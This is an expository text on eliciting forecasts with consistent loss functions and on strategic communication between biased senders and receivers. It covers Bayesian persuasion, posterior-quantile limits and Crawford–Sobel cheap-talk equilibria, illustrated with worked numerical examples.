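No loss makes the variance the best answer for every project. If one did, the best answer for a project certain to be worth 0 would be zero, because its variance is zero. The same would be true of a project certain to be worth 10. For a project equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, the expected loss from any answer is the average of its losses in those two certain cases. Zero has the lowest loss in both, so it would be the best answer here too. But this project's variance is 25, so the variance would not be the best answer.

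One can elicit the variance indirectly by asking for two numbers, the means of θ and θ². Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, point out that both means are elicitable and together determine the variance, which is the mean of θ² minus the square of the mean of θ.

All-or-nothing loss elicits the mode when the state takes separate values, as in the project example. But Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no loss does so for all continuous distributions with a single peak. Their proof uses almost flat distributions. Two of these can have peaks in quite different places while giving nearly the same probability to every interval, so the expected loss of any estimate is nearly the same under both. Dearborn and Frongillo showed that, for broad classes of continuous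 distributions, asking for several numbers doesn't help, because no finite list of elicitable quantities of the kind that includes means and quantiles is enough to work out the mode.

### Matching the loss to the target

Gneiting recommended that anyone who asks for a forecast either announce the loss in advance or name the feature they want. If they name a feature, they should score the answers with a loss that is *consistent* for it, meaning that reporting that feature minimises the expected loss. Researchers now treat this as standard. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) pairs squared error with mean forecasts and the unequal-penalty loss with quantile forecasts.

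In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show what happens when the reported statistic doesn't match the loss. They simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products and the forecasts of several people, including Hannah and Penny. Both knew all but the last part of each lifetime. Hannah knew that this part averaged one month, but Penny thought it averaged half a month. When both reported their means and were scored by absolute error, where lower is better, Penny scored 0.706 and Hannah 0.729. The true median of the last part is about 0.69 months, so Penny's mistaken mean of 0.5 was closer to it than Hannah's correct mean of 1. When both reported medians instead, Hannah scored 0.686 and Penny 0.754.

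A similar reversal can occur in real data even when both reports come from the same forecast. Hu and Kang reported the means and the 0.8-quantiles of one set of predictive distributions for trips to 76 Australian regions. The means had lower squared error in 19 of 28 quarters. Under a loss that penalizes underestimates four times as heavily as overestimates, the 0.8-quantiles did better in all 28. The evidence for the squared-error result is much weaker, because the interval for the average difference just included zero.

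Weather researchers often judge rain forecasts with a score called SEEPS, which gives every constant forecast the same expected score under the local climate. Taggart and Loveday found that SEEPS can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the forecaster's probabilities for the day are the same. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a response to the score for a difference of opinion about the weather.

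Even with a consistent loss, the average may not show why one forecaster beats another. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) split the average loss into a part due to miscalibration, which adjusting the forecasts could remove, and a part that reflects how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones. They applied this to forecasts of the variance of daily stock-index returns. Because the average return is close to zero, the variance is nearly the mean of the squared return, so a loss for means can be used to score the forecasts. A model that used trading data from within the day failed a standard calibration test, but its average loss was 1.775, against 2.522 for a simpler model that passed. Miscalibration added only 0.034 to the better model's loss. A receiver may also do better with a biased but well-informed source than with an unbiased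 one that knows little, if the bias is stable enough to correct.

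## Can a sender raise the receiver's estimate on average?

A sender cannot raise the receiver's estimate on average if the receiver minimises squared error, starts from a correct prior and understands how the sender chooses messages. The receiver's estimates then average to the prior mean, whatever the sender's reporting strategy. The sender can still influence how widely the estimates spread around that mean, which matters a great deal to some senders. If the receiver minimises absolute error instead, the sender's strategy can also change the average estimate.

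### Why the estimates average to the prior mean

Let P(m) be the overall probability of message m under the sender's strategy. The average estimate is the sum over messages of P(m) × E[θ|m], and E[θ|m] is itself a sum over states of θ × P(θ|m). Now P(m) × P(θ|m) is the probability that the state is θ and the message is m. Adding this up over all messages gives P(θ), the prior probability of the state. The average estimate is therefore the sum of θ × P(θ), or

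E[E[θ|m]] = E[θ].

This is the *law of iterated expectations*. In the project example, half of all projects pass the technical trial and get an estimate of 62, and the other half get 4, for an average of 33. Suppose the owner instead reveals only whether the project is worth 100. With probability 0.3 it is, and the estimate is 100. Otherwise the project is worth 0 with probability 4/7 and 10 with probability 3/7, so the estimate is 30/7, or about 4.3. The average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30/7, which is again 33.

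The proof makes no assumption about the sender's motives, so it holds even if the sender lies, chooses messages at random or says nothing. Wolitzky (2024) uses the same identity in *Lecture 4* to compare equilibria. In any informative equilibrium, the average of the receiver's estimates equals the estimate the receiver makes when messages are uninformative.

The estimate averages 33 across all projects, but the estimate for an individual project can be higher or lower. An owner who already knows that the project is worth 100 wants the trial, and one who knows that it is worthless does not. The good projects' gains from the trial, weighted by probability, equal the bad projects' losses.

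### Surprising the receiver

The receiver must also be right about the sender's strategy. Suppose the receiver expects the vendor to say truthfully whether a project is worth 100. If the vendor says yes every time, the estimate is always 100. If the vendor lies only about projects worth 10, it says yes 60% of the time. The estimate is 100 after a yes and 4.3 after a no, so the average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 4.3, or about 61.7.

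These gains last only as long as the receiver is mistaken. In an equilibrium, the receiver's expectations are correct and no sender can gain by deviating from them, so the averaging result holds. The temptation to deviate still limits what a sender can convey when messages carry no penalty. If lying does carry a penalty, a sender may incur it by inflating reports, only for the receiver to discount them and reach the same estimate on average.

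### Committing to a disclosure rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who removes the temptation by fixing a reporting rule before learning the state. The receiver sees both the rule and the resulting message, which the sender cannot distort or hide.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of all defendants, 30% are guilty. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

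The judge's average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the prior. Convictions double because the judge's decision switches from acquittal to conviction when the probability of guilt reaches one half. A squared-error receiver's estimate has no such jump, since it is a probability-weighted sum of the possible values. The prosecutor's trick would work on this receiver only if the sender's own payoff had a jump.

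Commitment is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it for registered clinical trials, where researchers must fix the design before enrolling anyone, and for schools that choose a grading policy before they see students' results. They also prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior, which makes this gain an upper limit for persuasion. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2026) calls the empirical literature outside the laboratory quite sparse and gives examples on quality scores for health insurance plans and the design of coarse ratings.

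### Which sets of estimates can a sender produce?

The receiver's estimates must average 33, but not every distribution with that average is possible. For example, no disclosure rule can produce estimates of 100 with probability 0.33 and 0 with probability 0.67, because the receiver estimates 100 only when certain that the project is worth 100, and only 30% of projects are worth that much.

The exact requirement is that the distribution of estimates be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior. *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* (2019) explains that we can make one by replacing the values in portions of the prior with each portion's average. The technical trial replaces the values of projects that pass with their average, 62, and the values of those that fail with theirs, 4.

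There is also a test that doesn't require finding the portions. The means must be equal, and for every threshold t,

E[max(a − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(θ − t, 0)].

In words, the estimates cannot exceed t by more, on average, than the states do. Pooling several states into one estimate offsets those above t with those below it, so it cannot increase the average excess. The impossible distribution fails this condition at t = 10, where its average excess is 0.33 × 90 = 29.7 and the prior's is 0.3 × 90 = 27.

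The converse, that every distribution that passes the test comes from some disclosure rule, is harder to prove. Curello and Sinander's *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) traces versions of the result back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) uses a characterisation of this kind to analyse senders who care only about the posterior mean.

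Suppose the vendor earns a fixed fee whenever the estimate reaches 50. Under its best rule, the vendor sends one message for all projects worth 10 or 100 and for 15% of the worthless ones. This message has probability 0.66 and leads to an estimate of exactly 50. The remaining projects are all worthless and get an estimate of 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern for a firm that lets customers try its product. Under the best trial, the customers who buy are only just willing to, and those who don't buy are sure the product doesn't suit them.

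If the fee requires an estimate of 60, the constraint on the average estimate would by itself allow a success rate of 33/60, or 0.55. The vendor can achieve at most 0.54, by pooling all the projects worth 100 with four-fifths of those worth 10. The remaining projects worth 10 are among the failures, where their value does not help the vendor.

### When does the sender want the estimates to spread?

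The rule a vendor prefers depends on how its payoff changes with the estimate. The table compares five rules for four vendors. The first vendor earns the estimate itself, as when the estimate sets the price. The second earns the square of the estimate, the third earns the square root, and the fourth earns a fee of 1 if the estimate is at least 50.

| What the rule reveals | Average estimate | Average square | Average square root | Chance of at least 50 |
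|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 1,089 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Trial result | 33 | 1,930 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| The best rule for a fee at 50 | 33 | 1,650 | 4.7 | 0.66 |
| Whether the project is worth 100 | 33 | 3,013 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Exact value | 33 | 3,030 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

A vendor whose payoff is linear in the estimate is indifferent between all disclosure rules. If disclosure costs anything, the vendor will prefer not to disclose.

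If the vendor's payoff is the square of the estimate, it is convex, and the vendor does best to reveal everything. Splitting one message into two more precise ones replaces a single estimate with two that have the same average. With a convex payoff, the average payoff from the two new estimates is at least the payoff from the old one. A square-root payoff is concave, so each split lowers the average payoff and the vendor does best to reveal nothing. Such a payoff could describe a vendor who dislikes risk and would rather have a certain 33 than a gamble with the same mean.

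Many payoffs are convex over some estimates and concave over others. A common assumption is that the payoff is S-shaped, meaning convex at low estimates and concave at high ones. The sender then reveals low states exactly and pools the high ones. Augias and Uhe (2025) show in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* that requiring the sender to be more informative shrinks the pool in the standard version of this problem.

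Curello and Sinander show that when the sender's payoff becomes more convex, in a sense they define, the sender never chooses a strictly less informative rule, whatever the prior. This does not guarantee more disclosure, because the old and new rules may reveal different things, so that neither is more informative than the other. Ruling this out requires a further condition on the payoff.

A sender reporting on two quantities may want to spread the receiver's estimates in one direction but not in another. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the quantities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender's payoff is the product of the two estimates. The sender does best by revealing only the sum of the quantities. The product of the estimates equals a quarter of their squared sum minus a quarter of their squared difference, so the payoff is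 convex in the sum, which the sender reveals, and concave in the difference, which the sender hides.

### A sender who wants the estimate to equal kθ

The senders in the table cared only about the estimate. Now take one whose ideal estimate is k times the state, with loss (kθ − a)². A cautious regulator, for example, might want estimates to respond only partly to the evidence. Expanding the square gives

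E[(kθ − a)²] = k²E[θ²] − 2kE[θa] + E[a²].

The receiver's estimate a is E[θ|m]. Once the message is known, a is a fixed number, so the expected value of θa given m is a². Averaging over messages gives E[θa] = E[a²], and the sender's expected loss becomes

k²E[θ²] + (1 − 2k)E[a²].

The only term in the sender's expected loss that depends on the disclosure rule is the one in E[a²], which is smallest when the sender reveals nothing and largest when the sender reveals everything. The sender wants to reveal everything if k is above ½, because the coefficient on E[a²] is then negative, and nothing if k is below ½. When k equals ½, every rule gives the same loss. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) proves this result in the same way.

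The ½ comes from comparing the sender's two options. When the state is one unit higher, the sender wants the estimate to rise by k. If the sender reveals the change, the estimate rises by 1 and misses the sender's target by 1 − k. If the sender hides it, the estimate stays put and misses by k. Revealing the change gives the smaller miss when k exceeds ½.

In the project example, a sender with k = 0.6 prefers full disclosure, which gives an expected loss of about 485, to no disclosure, which gives 873. With k = 0.4, the sender prefers no disclosure, because the losses are about 1,091 with full disclosure and 703 with none. A sender who wants the estimate to be double the true value prefers full disclosure, with a loss of 3,030 against 8,853.

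A constant bias does not change which disclosure rule the sender prefers. If the sender's ideal estimate is kθ + b, the expected loss gains the terms b² and 2b(kE[θ] − E[a]). The disclosure rule cannot affect either term, because E[a] always equals the prior mean. The department head, with k = 1 and b = 20, would therefore commit to revealing everything, for an expected loss of 400. Revealing nothing would give a loss of 400 plus the full variance of 1,941. The department head wants every estimate to be 20 higher but can't raise the average, so only the shared interest in accuracy affects the choice.

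Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same threshold for a lobbying group that can commission a study for a politician. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and some fixed extreme policy. The group commissions a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. This result doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed policy is, because that policy enters the loss in the same way as b.

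This is hard to reconcile with the common observation that industry-funded studies favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the industry may be unable to commit to not altering the results, or that its payoffs differ from those in the model. The simple threshold also depends on squared-error loss. As Munif and colleagues point out, a receiver with a different loss function would respond differently, and the step E[θa] = E[a²] would fail.

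### The median can be moved

A sender can raise the average estimate of a receiver who minimizes expected absolute error, because this receiver reports the median, and the average of the medians after each message can differ from the median with no message. The receiver estimates 10 with no message, 100 after a pass and 0 after a fail, so revealing the trial result raises the average estimate from 10 to 50. Revealing the exact value raises it to 33.

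How high can the average go? Put all the projects worth 100, which have probability 0.3, in a pool with an equal probability of worthless ones. In this pool, 0 and 100 are equally likely, so every number from 0 to 100 minimises the expected absolute error. Suppose the receiver settles ties as the sender likes and says 100. The remaining projects have a total probability of 0.4, of which 0.1 is at 0 and 0.3 is at 10, so their median is 10. The average estimate is

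0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.

No rule does better. A message can raise the estimate above 10 only if the probability that the project is worth 100, given the message, is at least ½. Since the prior probability of 100 is only 0.3, such messages can have a total probability of at most 0.6. All other messages lead to estimates of at most 10.

The sender can also lower the average estimate to 2 by pooling all the worthless projects with an equal probability of better ones, including every project worth 100. This pool has probability 0.8, and the receiver, again breaking ties in the sender's favor, gives it an estimate of 0. The remaining projects are all worth 10, so the average estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.

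Neither result depends much on the ties. If the sender puts slightly fewer worthless projects in the first pool, with probability 0.299 instead of 0.3, 100 is the only best estimate for the pool. The average is still 63.9.

The squared-error receiver would estimate 50 for the first pool and 7.5 for the rest, which average 33 as always. Each worthless project added to the pool lowers the mean. The median stays at 100 until more than half of the pool is worthless, so the sender can add one worthless project for each project worth 100 without lowering the median.

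The message that raises the average estimate to 64 neither helps nor hurts the absolute-error receiver. The expected absolute error is 31, the same as with no message, because an estimate of 10 would have been just as good in both pools. The sender raises the average by using the receiver's indifference between very different estimates.

Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2024), in *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching*, solve the problem for any prior and any quantile. Let F(x) be the prior probability that the state is at most x, and H(x) the probability that the receiver's estimate is at most x. For the median, a distribution of estimates is achievable, with ties settled as needed, exactly when

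max{0, 2F(x) − 1} ≤ H(x) ≤ min{2F(x), 1}

for every x. The upper limit holds because an estimate of x or less requires at least half of the posterior to be at x or below. The probability of such estimates can therefore be at most twice the prior probability of such states. The lower limit follows from the same argument applied to high values.

Kolotilin and Wolitzky show that everything between these limits is possible with a single disclosure rule. The sender ranks a hundred projects from worst to best, pairs each one in the lower half with the one 50 places above it, and reveals only which pair the project belongs to. In the example, this makes 20 pairs of 0 and 10, 20 pairs of 0 and 100, and 10 pairs of 10 and 100. The two values in a pair are equally likely, so both of them and every number between them are medians. Choosing the higher value in every pair gives an average of 64, and choosing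 the lower value gives 2.

Kolotilin and Wolitzky credit Benoît and Dubra (2011), who studied overconfidence, and Yang and Zentefis (2024) with very similar limits. If people's ranks in some skill are uniform between 0 and 1, the limits allow almost everyone's median estimate of their own rank to be above ½, even when everyone has updated correctly. The average of their posterior means must still be ½. If most people in a survey place themselves in the top half, that is therefore weak evidence of irrationality unless the survey also measures their mean estimates.

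### Naive receivers

The averaging result does not hold for a naive receiver. For example, a receiver who believes all the department head's inflated reports has an average estimate of 53.

A sender can raise the receiver's average estimate without lying. Suppose the owner always runs the technical trial but reports the result only if the project passes. A receiver who doesn't infer anything from silence will estimate 62 after a pass and 33 otherwise, for an average of 47.5. A receiver who understood the owner's strategy would treat silence as a fail and estimate 4, which brings the average back to 33.

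### When the two sides start from different priors

So far the sender and the receiver have had the same prior. Suppose the receiver's prior is as before, with a mean of 33, but the sender assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the values 0, 10 and 100, with a mean of 53. They agree on how the trial works, and each knows the other's prior. The sender expects the project to pass with probability 0.65, and so expects the receiver's estimate to average 0.65 × 62 + 0.35 × 4 = 41.7. If the trial revealed the exact value, the sender would expect the receiver's estimate to average 53.

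The sender and the receiver each expect the evidence to move the other's estimate toward their own. The sender's posterior mean would be 78.5 after a pass and 5.7 after a fail. The receiver thinks these results are equally likely, and so expects the sender's mean to fall from 53 to about 42.1.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that this holds quite generally and that more informative evidence strengthens the effect. Their simplest illustration is the case where the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and a signal, with weight α on the signal. If the sender's prior mean is m₁ and the receiver's is m₂, the sender expects the receiver's posterior mean to be

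(1 − α)m₂ + αm₁.

The more informative the signal, the larger α is, and the closer the expected estimate is to the sender's own prior mean.

A vendor who is paid the estimate is therefore no longer indifferent about disclosure. If it is more optimistic than the receiver, it wants the most informative trial available, and if it is more pessimistic, it would rather have no trial. So a vendor may be willing to be tested because it is sincerely optimistic, even if it knows nothing the receiver doesn't.

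The receiver and the vendor expect different averages, and at most one of them can be right. If projects are worth 0, 10 and 100 with the receiver's probabilities, the receiver's estimates will average 33 over many trials, which is less than the vendor expects. If the vendor's probabilities are correct, the estimates will average 41.7. The averaging result therefore needs a prior that is correct as well as shared.

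*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) needs no further conditions when there are only two possible states. With more states, the theorem requires that the ratio of the optimist's probability for a state to the pessimist's rises with the state, and that better trial results point consistently to higher states. The theorem can fail without the second condition. Suppose the sender is sure that the project is worthless, while the receiver is sure that it is worth either 10 or 100. A test can reveal only whether the project is worth exactly 10. The sender expects a negative result, which would lead the receiver to conclude that the project is worth 100. The sender, who is the pessimist here, therefore expects the evidence to move the receiver's estimate further from their own, and a vendor who believes their project is worthless would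 gladly pay for the test.

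## How much can a biased sender convey when messages cost nothing?

If a sender always wants the highest possible estimate, messages that cost nothing and that nobody can check, known as *cheap talk*, cannot change the estimate. A sender who wants the estimate to exceed the state by a fixed bias b can convey a rough range for the state, and the ranges widen as b grows. In cheap talk, the sender chooses the message after learning the state instead of committing to a disclosure rule in advance.

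### A sender who always wants more

Suppose the vendor's payoff equals the receiver's estimate, and the vendor uses two messages, one leading to an estimate of 20 and the other to 50. The vendor prefers 50 in every state, so it would never send the message that leads to 20. All messages in use must therefore lead to the same posterior mean. That mean must be 33, because the estimates average to the prior mean, which is 33. In *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on financial disclosure, Smith gives this proof for any sender who wants to maximise the estimate of a receiver with squared-error loss.

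In a *babbling equilibrium*, the messages are uninformative, as when the vendor always says "100". Every cheap-talk game has one, because the sender has no reason to choose messages carefully if the receiver ignores them.

The proof shows only that the vendor can't convey information about the mean, so the vendor could still reveal other information. Suppose the vendor says "A" for every worthless project, "B" for every project worth 10, and "A" for 66% of the projects worth 100 and "B" for the rest. The posterior mean is 33 after either message, so the vendor has no reason to lie, and what the receiver learns doesn't change the estimate. An absolute-error receiver would estimate 0 after "A" and 10 after "B", so the vendor would always say "B".

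With commitment, the vendor could raise an absolute-error receiver's average estimate from 10 to 64, but cheap talk cannot raise it at all. Every message the vendor uses must lead to the same average estimate, and an estimate above 10 requires the probability of 100 to be at least ½. The probability cannot be that high after every message when the prior is only 0.3.

### What the department head can say

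The department head wants an estimate 20 above the project's value. If the receiver took reports at face value, a department head with a worthless project would claim it was worth 10, because 10 is closer than 0 to the ideal estimate of 20. But a department head whose project is worth 10 would not claim 100, because the ideal estimate is then 30, which is 20 away from 10 and 70 away from 100.

So there is an equilibrium in which the department head reveals only whether the project is worth 100. The receiver estimates 100 or about 4.3, and in every state the department head prefers the estimate that a truthful report leads to. The residual variance falls from 1,941 to about 17. The messages can use any wording that both sides understand. This is one way the cycle of adding and subtracting 20 can end.

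In general, a sender will not report one state as a higher one if the two are more than 2b apart. The gaps here are 10 and 90, and 2b is 40. If the possible values were closer together, the department head would have more opportunities to exaggerate slightly.

### Why reports become intervals

In the standard example of Crawford and Sobel's model, the state is uniform between 0 and 1, both sides still have squared-error losses, and the sender's bias b is above zero. Every state now has others within 2b of it, so exact honesty fails.

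Between any two estimates x < y that the sender can bring about, the sender prefers the one closer to θ + b, which is x when θ + b is below their midpoint and y when it is above. The states that lead to each estimate therefore form an unbroken interval, and the receiver effectively learns from the message which interval contains the state.

The estimates must also be at least 2b apart. Let t be the state in which the sender is indifferent between x and y, so that t + b is their midpoint. The receiver chooses x only when the state is at most t, so x is at most t and therefore at least b below the midpoint. Since y is equally far above the midpoint, x and y are at least 2b apart, so only finitely many estimates fit between 0 and 1.

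Call the cutoffs between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and t_N = 1 at the ends. The receiver's best estimate for each interval is its midpoint. At the cutoff tᵢ, the sender must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side:

tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the intervals were equal, a sender at a cutoff would prefer the higher estimate, because the sender's ideal estimate is b above the cutoff. The extra length moves the higher interval's midpoint far enough from the cutoff to make the sender indifferent between the two estimates.

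The lengths of the N intervals must add up to 1, so the first has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.05, three intervals fit, because 2 × 0.05 × 6 = 0.6, but four do not, because 2 × 0.05 × 12 = 1.2. There are three equilibria:

| Intervals | Cutoffs | Estimates | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200, 0.700 | 0.0233 |
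| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0159 |

We can check the lower cutoff in the last row by adding the bias, which gives an ideal estimate of 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.300.

An interval of length ℓ has variance ℓ²/12, and the state falls in it with probability ℓ, so the residual variance is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. This comes to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With three intervals, the terms are 0.0093 and 0.0067.

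Low reports are more precise than high ones. In the example, the lowest interval is 0.133 long and the highest is 0.533. The receiver can take an unfavourable report from an upward-biased sender almost at face value, but a favourable one covers more than half of the possible states. Smith compares such reports to an analyst's buy, hold and sell recommendations, or to a manager who says that a project is going well and gives no details.

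Two intervals fit only if 4b is less than 1, so at a bias of ¼ or more the sender conveys nothing. Small biases also cause surprisingly large errors. With b = 0.01, the best equilibrium has seven intervals and a residual variance of 0.0033, so the typical error is about 0.06, almost six times the bias.

### Both sides want accuracy before the state is known

In every equilibrium, the receiver's expected loss is the residual variance. The sender's loss is (a − θ − b)², which on average equals the residual variance plus b², because the cross term, −2b E[a − θ], is zero when the estimates average to the prior mean. With b = 0.05, the sender's expected loss is 0.0184 with three intervals and 0.0858 when the sender conveys no information, including 0.0025 from the bias in each case.

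Before the sender learns the state, both sides therefore rank the equilibria in the same order. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under assumptions that also allow some losses other than squared error, both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. They also showed that if the two sides coordinate on that equilibrium, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

The agreement can end once the sender knows the state. If θ is 0.45, the sender's ideal estimate is 0.5, which is what the receiver would choose with no information. The estimate in the three-interval equilibrium is 0.3, so this sender would prefer that the receiver ignore all messages.

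### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Economists usually assume that the two sides play the most informative equilibrium. One reason is that both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state. But this preference doesn't guarantee that they will play it, because a receiver who expects babbling has no reason to listen.

*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposed a test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would not prefer the receiver to know the truth. Admitting the lowest state seems credible when everyone knows that the sender's bias is upward. In the example, the sender in state 0 wants an estimate of 0.05, and proving the state would lead to an estimate of 0, a miss of 0.05. The equilibrium with three intervals gives an estimate of 0.067, a miss of 0.017. The miss is 0.15 with two intervals and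 0.45 with babbling, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes. The paper showed that the test selects the equilibrium with the most intervals under a common regularity condition, which the uniform example satisfies.

Models with a slight tendency towards honesty can yield the same test. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes two. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. In the other, lying carries a small penalty. As these influences shrink towards zero, every equilibrium passes the test, provided that higher states go with higher messages and higher messages with higher estimates. Wolitzky adds that it is unclear how much either assumption could achieve without the other.

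Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also restrict both sides to strategies that respect an order on the messages. They then repeatedly remove any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Under the regularity condition, only the most informative equilibrium remains. Play also reaches this equilibrium if each side keeps responding optimally to the other's last strategy. In it, the sender uses only the highest messages available, so the theory predicts inflated language as well as coarse information.

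The result depends heavily on this restriction. In a simple coordination game from the same study, the sender and receiver have identical interests, but no strategies can be eliminated as inferior until the order on messages is imposed. That order is natural for numbers or grades, but less so for a conversation about an unfamiliar subject.

Under a stricter test, an equilibrium fails if the sender could upset it with an unexpected claim that seems to deserve belief. Joseph Farrell showed in 1993 that every equilibrium of the uniform example fails this test, including the most informative one. In the three-interval equilibrium, suppose the sender unexpectedly claims that the state is above 0.756. If the receiver believed this, the estimate would be 0.878. A sender in any state above 0.756 would prefer this to 0.733, and a sender in any lower state would not, so the claim seems to deserve belief,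 and believing it would upset the equilibrium.

### Absolute error and unequal penalties

If both sides have absolute-error losses, the intervals in the uniform example stay the same. The receiver now chooses the median of each interval, which for a uniform state is also the midpoint, and the sender still prefers whichever estimate is closer to θ + b. With b = 0.05, the three reports reduce the receiver's expected absolute error from 0.25 to about 0.103.

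When the prior is skewed, the largest bias b that still allows communication depends on the receiver's loss. Suppose the probability density falls linearly from 2 at a state of 0 to zero at a state of 1. Without a report, a squared-error receiver would estimate the prior mean, 0.333, and an absolute-error receiver would estimate the median, 0.293. For any communication to occur, a sender in the lowest state must be willing to admit it rather than accept that estimate, which requires b to be less than half the estimate. A squared-error receiver can therefore learn something if b is below 0.167, but an absolute-error receiver can do so only if b is below 0.146.

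Communication can also be coarse when the two sides agree on the ideal estimate in every state. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) studies senders and receivers who both want a to equal θ but weigh overestimates and underestimates differently. Suppose the receiver has absolute-error loss, while the sender's loss per unit is half as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate. At a cutoff, the sender is indifferent between the estimates on either side, so the higher one must be twice as far away as the lower one. Since both estimates are midpoints of their intervals, each interval must be twice as long as the one below it. With three intervals, the lengths are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

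Adding more intervals does not help much, because the largest one always covers at least half of the states. With infinitely many intervals, of lengths ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the expected absolute error is still 0.083, a third of its value with no report. With a fixed bias, by contrast, each interval is only 4b longer than the last, so all of them can be short when b is small.

The same doubling occurs with a squared-error receiver if the sender's loss weights squared overestimates a quarter as much as squared underestimates. The ratio of distances at the cutoff is then the square root of ¼, or ½.

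Because the two sides want the same estimate in each state, exact honesty is one equilibrium in Dilmé's model, but only if the sender knows the state perfectly. A sender who is slightly unsure prefers to err on the high side, while the receiver does not. Dilmé proves that this disagreement keeps reports coarse, however small the uncertainty is. One application is a cabinet whose ministers agree on the right level of spending but disagree about the political cost of overshooting it. A prime minister may learn more from ministers who want different levels of spending but have similar attitudes to missing the target.

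### Comparing two projects

A vendor who can't say anything useful about a single project may be able to when there are two. Suppose the projects' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the vendor wants the sum of the receiver's two estimates to be as high as possible. The vendor says which project is better, and the receiver estimates ⅔ for that one and ⅓ for the other. The estimates sum to 1 whichever project the vendor names, so the vendor gains nothing by lying. The message reduces the receiver's total expected squared error from 0.167 to 0.111.

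This comparison fails if the vendor cares four times as much about project A. The vendor would then get 4 × ⅔ + ⅓ = 3 from naming A and 4 × ⅓ + ⅔ = 2 from naming B, so it would always name A. A different comparison still works. All possible pairs of values form a square, and the vendor can report which side of a line through the centre the true pair lies on. If the line turns through half a circle, the two sides change places, so the vendor's gain from naming one side rather than the other changes sign. The gain changes smoothly as the line turns, so it must be zero at some angle.

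Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), prove that a biased sender can convey some information through costless messages when the state has two or more dimensions and the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's estimates and varies continuously with them. The state can have any prior density that is positive throughout a bounded convex region. In one of their examples, a news network wants its audience to think that two scandals are serious, but cares more about one of them. In equilibrium, playing up the favoured scandal makes the audience think it only slightly more serious, while playing up the other makes the audience think that one much more serious.

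Senders gain from such comparisons if they prefer one high and one low estimate to two average ones. In Wolitzky's example, a buyer chooses one of two products, whose values are independent and uniform, or an alternative whose value is also uniform. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from ½ to ⅔. A sender who prefers average estimates would do better to stay silent.

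These equilibria are vulnerable because they require the sender to be indifferent between messages. A vendor with a slight private preference for selling A might say "A" regardless of the values. Wolitzky considers their robustness an open question. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show, under mild conditions, that the usual kind of sender can still communicate if senders with different preferences are rare enough. Their result does not settle what happens when every sender has some small preference that the receiver cannot observe.

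### Why noise can help

Random errors in transmission can improve communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) assume that with a small probability the receiver gets a random message in place of the sender's, and cannot tell when this has happened. With b = 0.1 and no noise, the best equilibrium has two intervals and an expected loss of 0.0308. With an error rate of 1 in 126, one equilibrium has three intervals, divided at 0.04 and 0.32, and an expected loss of 0.0300.

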